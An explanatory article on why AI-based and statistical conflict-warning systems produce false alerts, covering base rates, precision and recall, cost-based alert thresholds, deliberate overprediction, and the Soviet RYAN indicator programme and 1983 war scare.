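# False alerts from AI-based conflict forecasting and strategic planning systems

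## What conflict-warning systems do and what counts as a false alert

Conflict early warning is the attempt to predict where violence is likely to break out or get worse, and how soon. Governments have paid for statistical work on the problem for decades. In 1994 the CIA convened a group of academics, the Political Instability Task Force, to advise on which states were in danger of failing. Foreign ministries, armed forces and aid agencies now also use software that detects unusual movements of ships or troops, and language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to requests.

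An alert is a system's warning that an attack or outbreak of violence is likely in a stated place and period. The alert is false if neither such violence nor preparation for an attack occurs there in that period. False alerts waste money and attention. They can also make a military crisis more dangerous, because a government that raises the readiness of its forces in response to one gives its opponent a real reason for concern.

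### Four kinds of system

Statistical conflict forecasts use records of past violence to estimate how much violence is coming. A prominent public example is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run together. Every month, VIEWS estimates how many people will die in state-based conflict in each country, for each month up to three years ahead. State-based conflict is fighting in which at least one side is a government. The project page, PRIO's *VIEWS*, also lists the probability that deaths will pass a given threshold, and a finer map of Africa and the Middle East in squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres.

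Military detectors look for unusual activity in the present. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European nations, switched on a detector called Nordic Warden in January 2025, after reports of damage to the Estlink 2 power cable in the Baltic on Christmas Day. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, Nordic Warden uses ships' own position broadcasts and other data to calculate a risk for each vessel that enters one of 22 areas of interest. If the risk looks serious, the system tracks the vessel in real time and sends a warning to the member nations and NATO.

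Language models for intelligence analysts work on text. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) cites REASON, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. REASON aimed to build software that suggests further evidence for an analyst's draft and marks weak steps in its reasoning. The software advises on a judgement that a person is making, so the analyst raises any alert that results.

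AI planning tools help a staff decide what to do. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a short commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, gives the American Maven Smart System as an example of software that fuses sensor data, detects and tracks objects, and supports decisions. Because Maven does all of these, the line between detection and planning is blurry in practice. Software that only does planning proposes possible courses of action. A false alert can enter its plans as an assumption. If the data it uses labels an exercise as an assault force, every option it proposes will be based on that mistake.

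Missile-warning satellites and radars differ from conflict-forecasting systems because they detect launches that have already happened. In 1983 Soviet warning systems indicated a possible incoming missile, and in 1995 Russian leaders had to work out whether a research rocket launched from Norway was a threat. In each case, the alarm would prove true or false within the flight time of a missile. A conflict forecast or a vessel's risk score, by contrast, concerns something that people may still decide not to do.

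### From raw data to a decision

The VIEWS forecast for Sudan that PRIO (2025) published on 10 December, for example, starts from reports of fighting by journalists, aid workers and others. Coders at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) turn these reports into event data, which are records of who did what to whom, when and where, with a best estimate of the deaths. The data omit battles that nobody reports and may count a battle twice if two agencies describe it differently.

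The modellers add up the deaths by country and month and combine them with data on the economy, climate, geography and political institutions. A model fitted to earlier years then produces a score, which for VIEWS is a number of deaths. For Sudan in 2026 the score was 4,300, more than double the figure from a month earlier. The model can give too much weight to the recent past, and its data on that period are already out of date. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting contest in which the teams had data up to the end of April for forecasts that started in July, so none of them could have taken a ceasefire in May into account.

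A forecast number of deaths becomes an alert only when it crosses a threshold that somebody has chosen, and the Sudan forecast shows how much this choice matters. If the threshold is 25 deaths in a month, Sudan would be above it almost permanently, since 4,300 a year is about 360 a month. If the user wants alerts only for countries where next year looks worse than this one, Sudan triggers none, because UCDP had already recorded about 7,200 deaths there in 2025. If the trigger is a forecast that doubles within a month, Sudan triggers one. The VIEWS team's annual report to a funder, PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), lists the difficulty of putting forecasts in context without a threshold or baseline, and mentions talks with the UN's humanitarian data service about automatic alerts of rising risk.

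Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, called the Sudan forecast a "clear warning bell" that things might get much worse. The same press release gave a central estimate below the 2025 death toll and described the figures as best estimates that diplomacy or outside intervention could change. The warning was consistent with the lower estimate because the outlook had worsened sharply. But an official who saw only the quotation would have briefed a minister quite differently from one who saw only the number.

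How officials get from a warning to a decision is usually not public, but the European Union's procedure is one of the better documented. *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, published by the EU's own security think tank, EUISS, describes it. A statistical index ranks countries by their risk of violence over the next one to four years. Its developers tuned it to err towards false alarms because they considered underestimating a risk worse. Intelligence and regional experts add what the index cannot capture, such as a new military alliance. Senior managers then receive a list of 20 cases and choose 10, weighing the EU's interests and leverage along with the risk. They can therefore drop a country for reasons unrelated to whether the alert was sound, or keep one with a weak alert because it matters to the EU.

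### Counting right and wrong alerts

In an example with invented counts, a ministry watches 1,000 country-months (one country for one month each) and afterwards sorts them by whether the system raised an alert and whether an attack came.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **No alert** | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all periods in which an attack happens, which is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that prove right, which is 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of attacks that the system warned of, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which the system raised an alert, which is 60 of 950, or about 6%.

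People confuse the false-alarm rate, which is 6% here, with the share of alerts that are false, which is 60%. A vendor can truthfully advertise a 6% false-alarm rate for a system whose alerts are wrong more often than right. The gap between the two figures widens as attacks become rarer.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so measuring it requires the stated probabilities, which the table doesn't include. If the system had attached a probability of 40% to each of its 100 alerts, it would be well calibrated on them, since 40 attacks followed. If it had attached 80% to each, its precision and recall would be the same, but the probabilities would be much too high. That difference matters a lot to a minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy.

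Probabilities also provide information that a single expected number leaves out. Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts. The first gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, for a mean of 1.2. The second gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two, for the same mean. (The article says one death instead of two, but its stated mean of 1.2 requires two.) An alert set to go off at one expected death would go off for both forecasts, although only the first includes a possible massacre.

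### How the window and the definition change the count

These figures mean little until someone defines what counts as an attack, where, and by when. UCDP counts fighting over government or territory as an armed conflict once it involves a state on at least one side and has killed 25 people in a calendar year. A version of VIEWS for the UN's commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) uses a much stricter threshold for countries. According to ESCWA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it gives the probability of at least 25 deaths in a single month for a country, and of at least one death for a grid square. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* includes forecasts of "any violence", defined as at least one battle death, over windows of 3 and 12 months. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) counts events instead of deaths, in four-week periods, and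 its *CAST methodology* sets no minimum number of deaths for a battle.

Suppose a system issues an alert on 1 March for a country at peace, and soldiers and rebels kill eight people in a clash on 10 May. The alert is right if the test is "any violence" within three months, but false if the test is 25 deaths in a month. If the clash happens on 10 June instead, a three-month alert is false but a twelve-month alert is still right. If the two sides exchange fire and nobody dies, only a count of events like ACLED's records the clash.

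Longer forecast windows make more alerts correct without any improvement in the model, and they make each alert less useful. They also complicate counting because the forecasts overlap. If a system issues a twelve-month forecast every month, one clash can count as twelve correct alerts, or one quiet period as twelve false ones.

The size of the area matters as much. Hegre and colleagues report that 87% of country-months in their data have no deaths, against 99% of grid-square months, so the base rate of deadly months is far lower for the smaller unit. According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares along the border of Kenya and Somalia for the first half of 2023, but only 7 squares reached that level. At least 12 of the 19 predictions were therefore wrong, although an alert for Somalia as a whole would have been right. The developers of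 a competing model, which predicted 8 squares, chose this stretch of border for the comparison, so it illustrates the effect of area size but is weak evidence of how often VIEWS over-warns elsewhere.

Countries already at war distort the count in the other direction. An alert for Sudan or Yemen is almost certain to come true and almost worthless, and a system that issues many such alerts will have high precision. Outbreaks in countries without recent violence are much harder to predict, so a precision figure that combines the two kinds of alert can make a system look much better than it is. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found considerable variation in the key parameters across systems. Because of this variation, published error rates from different systems are mostly not comparable.

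### Judging an alert after the fact

Even with the definitions fixed, some of the 60 false alerts in the table might not be false. A government may have prepared an attack and then called it off. An alert in that case was not false, but it is counted as false because event data record violence, not plans. Researchers could correct the count only with intelligence or, decades later, archival records.

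Preparation for conflict is hard to recognise even when it is visible. In May 2024 China held a large exercise around Taiwan, Joint Sword-2024A. According to RSIS, governments could have interpreted it as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for conflict. Much of the sensor data would look the same in each case. An alert that week would have been recorded as false, perhaps correctly.

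An attack can also come after the period an alert covers. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, announced a withdrawal, and invaded in February 2022. An April 2021 alert for an invasion within three months would have been false under any rule with a fixed deadline, but it would have been a better guide to the following year than no alert.

A successful warning can be recorded as a false alert if someone acts on it and the attacker then backs down. EUISS notes that when a crisis does not happen, nobody believes that it was imminent or that prevention made the difference. This argument is sound, but it is also very convenient for anyone who sells or runs a warning system, and it applies only where somebody acted. EUISS's own account suggests that often nobody does. EU country teams usually get no extra budget to follow up a warning and are not obliged to do so, and prevention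 efforts in Georgia grew only after the 2008 war had begun. Successful prevention therefore probably does not explain many of the false alerts from an annual risk index. The claim is more plausible for a detector like Nordic Warden, since a patrol ship can reach a suspicious tanker within hours and the tanker can change course. But an innocent tanker might also change course, so the change does not show that the warning was correct.

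Finally, the risk may have been real even though no attack followed. If alerts at 40% are well calibrated, about six in ten will be followed by no attack, and it takes a long run of forecasts, not a single case, to show whether 40% was the right number. A count of false alerts taken from event data is therefore a count of alerts with no matching record of violence. It probably overstates the number of mistakes, by an amount that nobody can measure well.

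### Who uses these systems

PRIO reported in February 2026 that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning and to improve forecasting in general. More than 2,300 users downloaded its datasets from the UN's humanitarian data platform in 2025. PRIO says it rarely learns what users do with the forecasts, because the matter is politically sensitive. So there is good evidence that governments see these forecasts, but very little about what any government has done because of a false alert.

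Use of newer AI tools looked limited in the spring of 2025. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of policymakers at an EU workshop that March. Most used quantitative data regularly, but few had adopted AI tools, because they lacked access, training and trust in the data. Balakrishnan and colleagues found in April 2025 that British and American intelligence agencies had not adopted AI warning tools on a large scale, although the US military had used one, Raven Sentry, to predict Taliban attacks. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and adoption may well have increased too.

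The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is working with the VIEWS team on a fund that would release money for food crises before they peak, with a conflict index as part of the trigger. PRIO describes the aim as a protocol that feeds the forecasts into decisions automatically, as far as feasible. The fund had not launched when PRIO reported this.

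## Setting the alert threshold when attacks are rare

Lowering the alert threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alerts. The severity of this tradeoff depends mostly on the base rate, which is very low for the events governments most want to be warned about.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose an attack happens in 1 month out of 1,000, and a system warns of 90% of attacks and raises an alert in 2% of quiet months. In 100,000 months there will be 100 attacks and 99,900 quiet months. The system will raise 90 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so about 4.3% of its alerts will be correct.

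The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.01998), or 0.043.

Before the alert, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. An alert is 45 times as likely in a month with an attack as in a quiet month (90% against 2%), a number called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by 45 gives 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22. The alert is therefore strong evidence, since it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 4.3%. It is a mistake for an official to ignore the alert because it is probably false, or to treat it as confirmation of an attack.

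For half of the alerts to be right, the system could raise only 90 false alerts in those 99,900 quiet months, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, which is 22 times lower than the original 2%. Better recall hardly helps, since a system that caught every attack but still raised alerts in 2% of quiet months would have a precision of only 4.8%.

The base rate matters just as much. If attacks came in 5% of months, the same system's alerts would be right 70% of the time. This favors running a detector only where other evidence already points to trouble. But the calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 2% in tense periods. The rate probably rises, because tense months look much more like the run-up to an attack than ordinary months do. Another option is to forecast something more common. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), who name rarity as one of the main obstacles to forecasting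 crises, propose predicting the US State Department's travel advisories. Users would get more correct alerts, but each would be less informative about war because the advisories also cover health emergencies.

A base rate of 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable assumption. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, calculated the monthly risk that violence restarts in a country after a given period of peace, counting any month with at least one death from armed conflict as violent. The risk is close to 40% just after fighting stops, 0.5% after two years of peace and around 0.2% after ten years. Because these figures include months with a single death, the base rate for a large attack on a country long at peace must be lower still.

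### Forecasts of coups and revolts

Real forecasts show the same problem. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecast removals of national leaders that broke their countries' rules, whether by coup, armed revolt, mass protest or assassination. The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force paid for the work. The model combined seven smaller models, on themes such as protest, inflation and unrest in neighbouring countries, and estimated the probability of such a removal in each country each month.

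Between March 2001 and March 2014 such a change happened in 44 of 25,748 country-months, a base rate of 0.17%. The appendix gives full counts at two thresholds:

| | Threshold 0.43% | Threshold 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 22 | 4 |
| False alerts | 2,199 | 77 |
| Recall | 50% | 9.1% |
| Precision, same month | 0.99% | 4.9% |
| Precision, within six months | 4.37% | 52% |

At the lower threshold, an analyst would have received about 14 alerts a month for 13 years, with one correct alert every seven months. At the higher threshold, the analyst would have received an alert about every two months, and the model would have missed 40 of the 44 changes. The researchers fitted the model on most of these months, which would normally make the results look better than they would on new data. In the separate test period, precision was 7.4%, but that is based on only two correct alerts.

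Many of the false alerts named the right country in the wrong month, so the last row of the table also counts an alert as correct if it fell within six months of a leadership change. Beger and colleagues found 75 false alerts that met this test at the lower threshold, which raises the number of correct alerts from 22 to 97 out of 2,221. At the higher threshold they found 38, which raises the number from 4 to 42 out of 81.

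The jump in precision from 4.9% to 52% is partly fair, because a foreign ministry usually wants to know whether a government is in danger this half-year, and an alert that comes three months early is still useful. But the longer window also makes the test easier, since the chance of a leadership change in any six-month period is already about 1%. The appendix's wording would also count an alert as correct if it came after the leader had fallen. Precision also doesn't account for the changes that the model missed. The main text reports precision of about 50% and recall of about 25%, but that recall comes from the test period, when the model caught two of eight changes. Over the whole period, recall at the same threshold was 9.1%.

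Ward et al. (2013) found a similar result in an earlier test of a civil-war model that used variables from a well-known study by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin. At a threshold of 50%, the model predicted 2 of 33 outbreaks and raised no false alerts. At 10%, it predicted 18 outbreaks and raised 244 false alerts, so precision fell from 100% to about 7%.

When events are rare, an alert threshold of 50%, or "more likely than not", usually produces no alerts. In Beger and colleagues' forecasts for April to September 2014, the highest probability was 28%, for Ukraine. Thailand ranked fifth, at 6%. A Thai court removed the prime minister on 7 May, and the army took power two weeks later.

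### Why accuracy and ROC curves look so good

Accuracy is the share of all periods that a model classifies correctly. Leadership changes are so rare in the data that a model that never raises an alert is 99.8% accurate. At the lower threshold, the real model caught half of the events but was less accurate, at 98.8% according to Beger and colleagues or 91.4% according to the counts in their table. They call this the accuracy paradox, and it is reason enough to ignore any accuracy figure for a rare event.

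The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is a better measure. It plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen month with an event than to a randomly chosen month without one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The leadership-change model had a fairly high area of 0.839 in the test period, even though its precision was only 7.4%.

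The curve can look this good because it doesn't depend on the base rate of attacks. Recall depends only on the months with attacks, and the false-alarm rate depends only on the quiet months. A system with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate is close to the ideal corner of the graph whether attacks happen every other month or once a century.

In *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, Mueller and Rauh (2016) describe a model that predicted the outbreak of civil war a year ahead. It reached a recall of almost 90% at a false-alarm rate of 20%, which they reasonably call "pretty good" for this kind of forecast. But civil wars begin in only about 2% of country-years, so at that recall the model issues about 12 warnings for each correct one. When explaining the curve, they confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of warnings that are false, although their arithmetic uses the correct definition.

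A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it falls when quiet months greatly outnumber attacks because those months produce more false alerts. The system with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate has a precision of 4.3%, near the bottom of the graph. Random guessing would have a precision equal to the base rate, 0.1%. The graph therefore shows users both that the system's alerts are 43 times as likely to be correct as random guesses and that nearly all of them are false.

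An ROC curve for all cases can also hide weaker performance on the hard ones. Mueller and Rauh's 2021 model, which combined newspaper text with each country's history of conflict, had an area under the curve of 0.92 over all cases but 0.79 for countries with no conflict deaths in at least ten years. A version that used only conflict history also did very well overall, because it had mostly learned which countries had recently been at war, but it was not significantly better than chance in the long-peaceful countries.

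ROC curves are still useful for comparing two models before anyone has chosen a threshold, and a reader who knows the base rate can work out the precision at any point on the curve. The figures on a precision-recall curve don't carry over to places with a different base rate. Camacho, Hernández Pedraza and Eyzaguirre (2026), in a student paper on conflict in African grid squares, report an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 with 52% precision and 72% recall. That precision is seven times that of the leadership-change model, and I suspect most of the gap comes from how common conflict was in their data.

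Anyone buying or using a system should ask for its precision and recall at the threshold in use, along with the base rate in the test data. The most important figures are those for places without recent violence.

### Working out the threshold from costs

Beger and colleagues set their thresholds by maximising the F-score, which combines precision and recall into one number and, in the version they used, weights them equally. This convention is convenient for comparing models, but it is not based on what a user loses through a false alert or a missed attack.

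A threshold for decisions has to come from those losses. Let D be the harm of acting on a false alert and B the benefit of acting on a true one, each measured against doing nothing. If p is the probability that an attack is coming, acting brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × D. The gain is larger when

p > D ÷ (D + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to B. If D is one fiftieth of B, as it might be for ordering new satellite images, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If D is nine times B, as it might be for a pre-emptive strike, the threshold is 90%. The 4.3% alert therefore justifies ordering the images but is far below the threshold for a strike. One system can serve both decisions if its operators publish probabilities and let each user set a threshold for each action.

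A better detector is unlikely to close that gap. If attacks occur in 1 month out of 1,000 and the detector has 90% recall, 90% precision requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, or one false alert in 10,000 quiet months. For a single border, that is one false alert in more than 800 years, a rate too low to confirm from that border's history.

The benefit B also has to allow for actions that fail. In the 2021 framework by Mueller and Rauh, a policymaker pays for an intervention whether or not the warning was right, and the intervention prevents a real conflict only some of the time. D is then the cost of the intervention, and B is the chance of success times the damage averted, minus that same cost. Putting these into the rule gives a threshold of

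cost of intervention ÷ (chance of success × damage averted)

Suppose that a mediation mission costs 1 unit, a war does 500 units of damage, and the mission prevents one war in ten. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. If the mission prevents only one war in fifty, the threshold rises to 10%, and the 4.3% alert no longer justifies the mission. A mild measure that rarely works can therefore require a higher probability of war than a more expensive measure that usually works.

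The rule applies to the probability of the individual case, which can be well below the average for all alerts. In the leadership-change data, moving from the higher threshold to the lower one added 18 correct alerts and 2,122 false ones, or about 118 false alerts for each extra correct one. The average at the lower threshold is 100 to one, so a user who relied on the average would lower the threshold a little too far. The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. If a system overstates the risk, its users will take measures that the real risk doesn't justify.

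Nobody knows D and B precisely. For a strike, D includes a war that might otherwise never have happened, and reasonable people will disagree about the size of D by a factor of ten or more. The rule is still useful because anyone who wants to act on the 4.3% alert has to believe that B is more than 22 times D. A committee can debate that claim much more productively than whether the alert is "credible".

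### Overpredicting on purpose

Some developers deliberately choose a low threshold, as the EU's developers did for its conflict index. The Global Early Warning Tool is a useful case because its developers published the share of its alerts that were false. It belongs to the Water, Peace and Security partnership, which includes the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation. The tool covers Africa and much of southern and western Asia, and predicts which districts will have at least ten deaths from organised violence in the next 12 months. It uses a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

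WRI's forecasting model caught 86% of the conflicts in its test data, a measure known as recall. The headline of WRI's announcement (2019) called this an "86% success rate", and later writers have wrongly repeated it as 86% accuracy. WRI's *Leveraging Water Data in a Machine Learning–Based Model for Forecasting Violent Conflict* reports that half of the model's conflict predictions were false.

That average combines very different results for ongoing and emerging conflicts. According to Water, Peace and Security, the model caught more than nine in ten ongoing conflicts, and under 1% of its alerts about them were false. It caught six in ten emerging conflicts, and about 80% of its alerts about them were false. The developers tested it only on data from January to June 2018, so these shares could easily differ in another year.

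In *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman reported a similar result more openly. Their model of communal and criminal violence in Liberia predicted up to 88% of the violence in 2012, but they state in the abstract that it also produced many false positives and that its overall accuracy was between 33% and 50%. They still thought governments and peacekeepers could use the predictions.

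The argument for overprediction is that an early warning works like a medical screening test. A cheap first test should miss as few cases as possible, because a more careful second test will sort out the false alarms. WRI's *We Predicted Where Violent Conflicts Will Occur in 2020* makes this comparison and calls for further analysis of any conflict the tool detects. The cost rule supports this argument. When one alert in five is right, a follow-up is worthwhile if its benefit in a true case is more than four times its cost in a false one. A follow-up that takes a few days of an analyst's time should easily meet that condition.

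Catching a new conflict early may also have unusually large benefits. Almost 90% of the outbreaks that Mueller and Rauh counted in 2021 came within two years of earlier violence in the same country, so preventing the first outbreak could avert several later ones. Waiting for more certainty helps surprisingly little. In their 2016 article, they estimated that waiting until a civil war has started reduces the number of interventions per success from five to three, and by then prevention is much harder.

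The arguments against a low alert threshold mostly concern what happens after an alert. In *Preventing climate-change related conflict*, a policy brief from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), Hirblinger (2026) criticises the tendency to calibrate forecasting systems to overpredict. He warns that false alerts can misdirect and waste the capacity for prevention. He adds that the model's predictions come without reasons, so people have to interpret them, and that where such people are lacking, the technology could slow local responses.

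This objection is strong when the number of alerts is large. For the year from October 2019, the tool marked about 2,000 districts as at risk, 14% of those it covered. If half of those alerts were false, as in the test data, users had about 1,000 false alerts to find and clear. Users who lack the capacity to check alerts cannot tell which are false, just as a medical screening programme without second tests cannot tell which of its worried patients are ill. Repeated false alerts may also teach users to stop reading the list.

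Overprediction is hardest to defend where an alert releases money automatically, because there is no second check before the money is released. The UN's humanitarian office already uses automatic triggers for natural disasters. In the Philippines, it acts before a typhoon if the forecast puts the chance of the storm damaging 80,000 houses in a set area above 50%. OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data (2022) reviewed whether conflict forecasts could be used in the same way and saw no immediate use for them. The review cited their poor record on new conflicts and the weak link between a predicted conflict and the aid that people would need. Ten deaths in a year, for instance, are a poor guide to how many families will need food. The FAO's planned fund, whose trigger includes a conflict index, will have to overcome both problems.

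Overprediction therefore seems reasonable for a list that analysts will check, but not for one that triggers action without a check. The same list reaches users who will check it and users who won't. WRI's *Water, Peace & Security Partnership* names defence, development, diplomacy and disaster relief as sectors the tool can help. A relief agency loses very little if it checks its wells after a false alert, but a defence ministry may lose a great deal if it moves troops after the same alert. The developers chose the alert threshold with minor precautions in mind.

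## Choosing and cleaning the data

Data that exaggerate the danger can cause false alerts even when the alert threshold is well chosen. Collectors may look only for signs of an attack, news databases may record one event many times, and an opponent may plant false information.

### Operation RYAN's indicators

Operation RYAN (a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack") was a Soviet programme of the 1980s that looked for signs of a Western nuclear attack and little else. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, traces it to a closed meeting of KGB officers in May 1981. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB would work with Soviet military intelligence to detect it.

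KGB stations abroad received their first instructions that November and a standing assignment in February 1983. The KGB assumed that even a secret decision to attack would require consultations and preparations that an observer could see. Officers were to watch for lights burning late in government offices and unusual movements of important people. The London station had to monitor the price paid to blood donors, which could not have revealed anything because British donors are unpaid. It also had to visit meat plants to look for mass slaughter and long-term cold storage.

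Soviet intelligence had tried something similar before the German invasion of 1941. It watched the price of mutton in occupied Europe, expecting that the German army would need sheepskin coats for a Russian winter and that slaughtering the sheep would lower the price. But Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter fighting. Fischer thinks the KGB may have taken some of its 1980s indicators from the old files.

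According to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, the list had grown to 292 indicators in a KGB catalogue from the middle of the decade. They covered politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. One of the places to watch was the White House car park. The full catalogue looks more sensible than the indicators about blood and meat suggest. It included, for example, the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

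But most of the indicators also appear in peacetime. During NATO's annual exercises in the autumn of 1983, 16,000 American troops flew to Europe. Staff put on protective suits, moved to an alternate headquarters and practised a new format for orders to release nuclear weapons. The catalogue listed troop transfers, protective gear and changes in communications as signs of a coming attack.

A sign that is also common in ordinary weeks is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that ministry lights burn late in 90% of the weeks before an attack and in 60% of ordinary weeks. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing the lights on late multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5. Ten signs of that strength would be a serious warning if they were independent, because together they would multiply the odds by about 58, but a single military exercise or budget crisis can set off all ten. An analyst who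 counts them as separate evidence will treat such an exercise as a strong sign of war.

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between the KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's security service, whose foreign branch Markus Wolf led. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, warned against being deceived by the large number of Western measures and the indicators that pointed to them. He also noted that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might set off only some of the indicators. He proposed keeping only the indicators that were indispensable to a surprise attack.

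That would have shortened the list without making it much more reliable. A nuclear strike requires a working command link, but the link also works on every ordinary day. A useful indicator has to be common before attacks and rare at other times, and Shapkin's rule covered only the first condition.

### Why stations reported what they did not believe

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described the reporting as a vicious circle. Headquarters in Moscow required its stations to send alarming information even if their officers doubted it. Headquarters was then alarmed by the reports and demanded more.

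The incentives make his account plausible. RYAN was a priority in each station's annual work plan, and an officer who kept finding nothing would have appeared to be neglecting it. Yuri Shvets, who served in the KGB's Washington station, recalled that the programme took up an inordinate amount of time and that its reports went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. A Soviet leader would have read about lit windows and troop flights without learning that the officers who reported them were unimpressed.

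In 1941, Stalin received detailed warnings of the German invasion, explained them away, and afterwards blamed his intelligence services. Fischer argues that this is why the KGB's RYAN program used an explicit worst-case method, which made it less likely to dismiss a real warning but more likely to raise a false alert.

Gordievsky was for a long time the West's only source on RYAN, so his account calls for some caution. But British intelligence debriefed him 150 times and found no significant inaccuracies, and Shvets and another former KGB officer, Oleg Kalugin, later confirmed that the programme existed. East German files confirm its scale, showing that the KGB had earmarked 300 positions for it by 1984. They also show that such a programme can continue long after its purpose has gone, since monthly reports were still being produced in April 1989, well after the two sides had begun to disarm.

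The obvious check is to collect signs of peace as well as signs of war. Headquarters could ask a station to count lit windows every Tuesday and report the number, high or low, instead of asking it to report suspicious lights. After a year, headquarters would know what count is normal. It could also ask about things that would not be expected before an attack, such as soldiers going on leave, senior officials taking holidays abroad, or troops flying home on the day an exercise was due to end. A report that nothing has changed should count as a completed assignment, because otherwise officers will find something to report.

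### The KGB's computer model

The KGB also used a computer model, known as VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise". The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a top-secret report that the US government partly declassified in 2015. According to the report, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength, and about 200 people kept it up to date.

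The model set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical level, below which the USSR would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out passage adds that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. However, the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had drawn up plans based on it.

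The score measured strength and contained no direct measure of American intentions. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior. A stagnant Soviet economy could therefore bring the warning closer even if Washington did nothing. A model can give a false warning of war even when it is right about the military balance, and the data here may have been good. The board cited American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required.

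No one could have fully tested whether 40 was the right threshold, either. The model used factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War, and no country had ever launched a nuclear first strike on another nuclear power. But the KGB could have run the model on data from the 1950s, when the United States had a far larger nuclear advantage and did not attack. A score below 40 for those years would have been a good reason to distrust the threshold.

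The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and it turned a confusing question into a number. But the board said it did not know how far the model influenced the Politburo's thinking, and much of its account rests on sources whose names are blacked out. According to Wolf's note, the KGB was still planning the technology to transmit and evaluate RYAN reports in real time in August 1984. This may have been a separate system for handling indicators, but it gives some reason to doubt that the KGB's computers were already running smoothly.

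### How close 1983 came to war

In November 1983, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83, which ended in a simulated release of nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet planners believed these missiles could reach targets in the western USSR within minutes.

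According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram to its stations in western Europe on 8 or 9 November, wrongly reporting that American forces in Europe had gone on alert. Headquarters listed several possible explanations, including the recent bombing of the US Marine barracks in Lebanon, upcoming army manoeuvres, and the start of a countdown to a nuclear strike. It asked the stations to confirm the alert and assess these explanations. Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew later wrote that the world had come "frighteningly close" to nuclear war.

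The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board largely supported the view that the danger was serious. After reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, it concluded that key Soviet leaders had feared an attack. During the exercise, Soviet forces had taken steps previously seen only in actual crises, such as putting air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The board wrote that the United States may unknowingly have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, an article in The Strategist by a writer who had studied 57 American intelligence documents on the period, goes further and says the world was on the brink of nuclear war.

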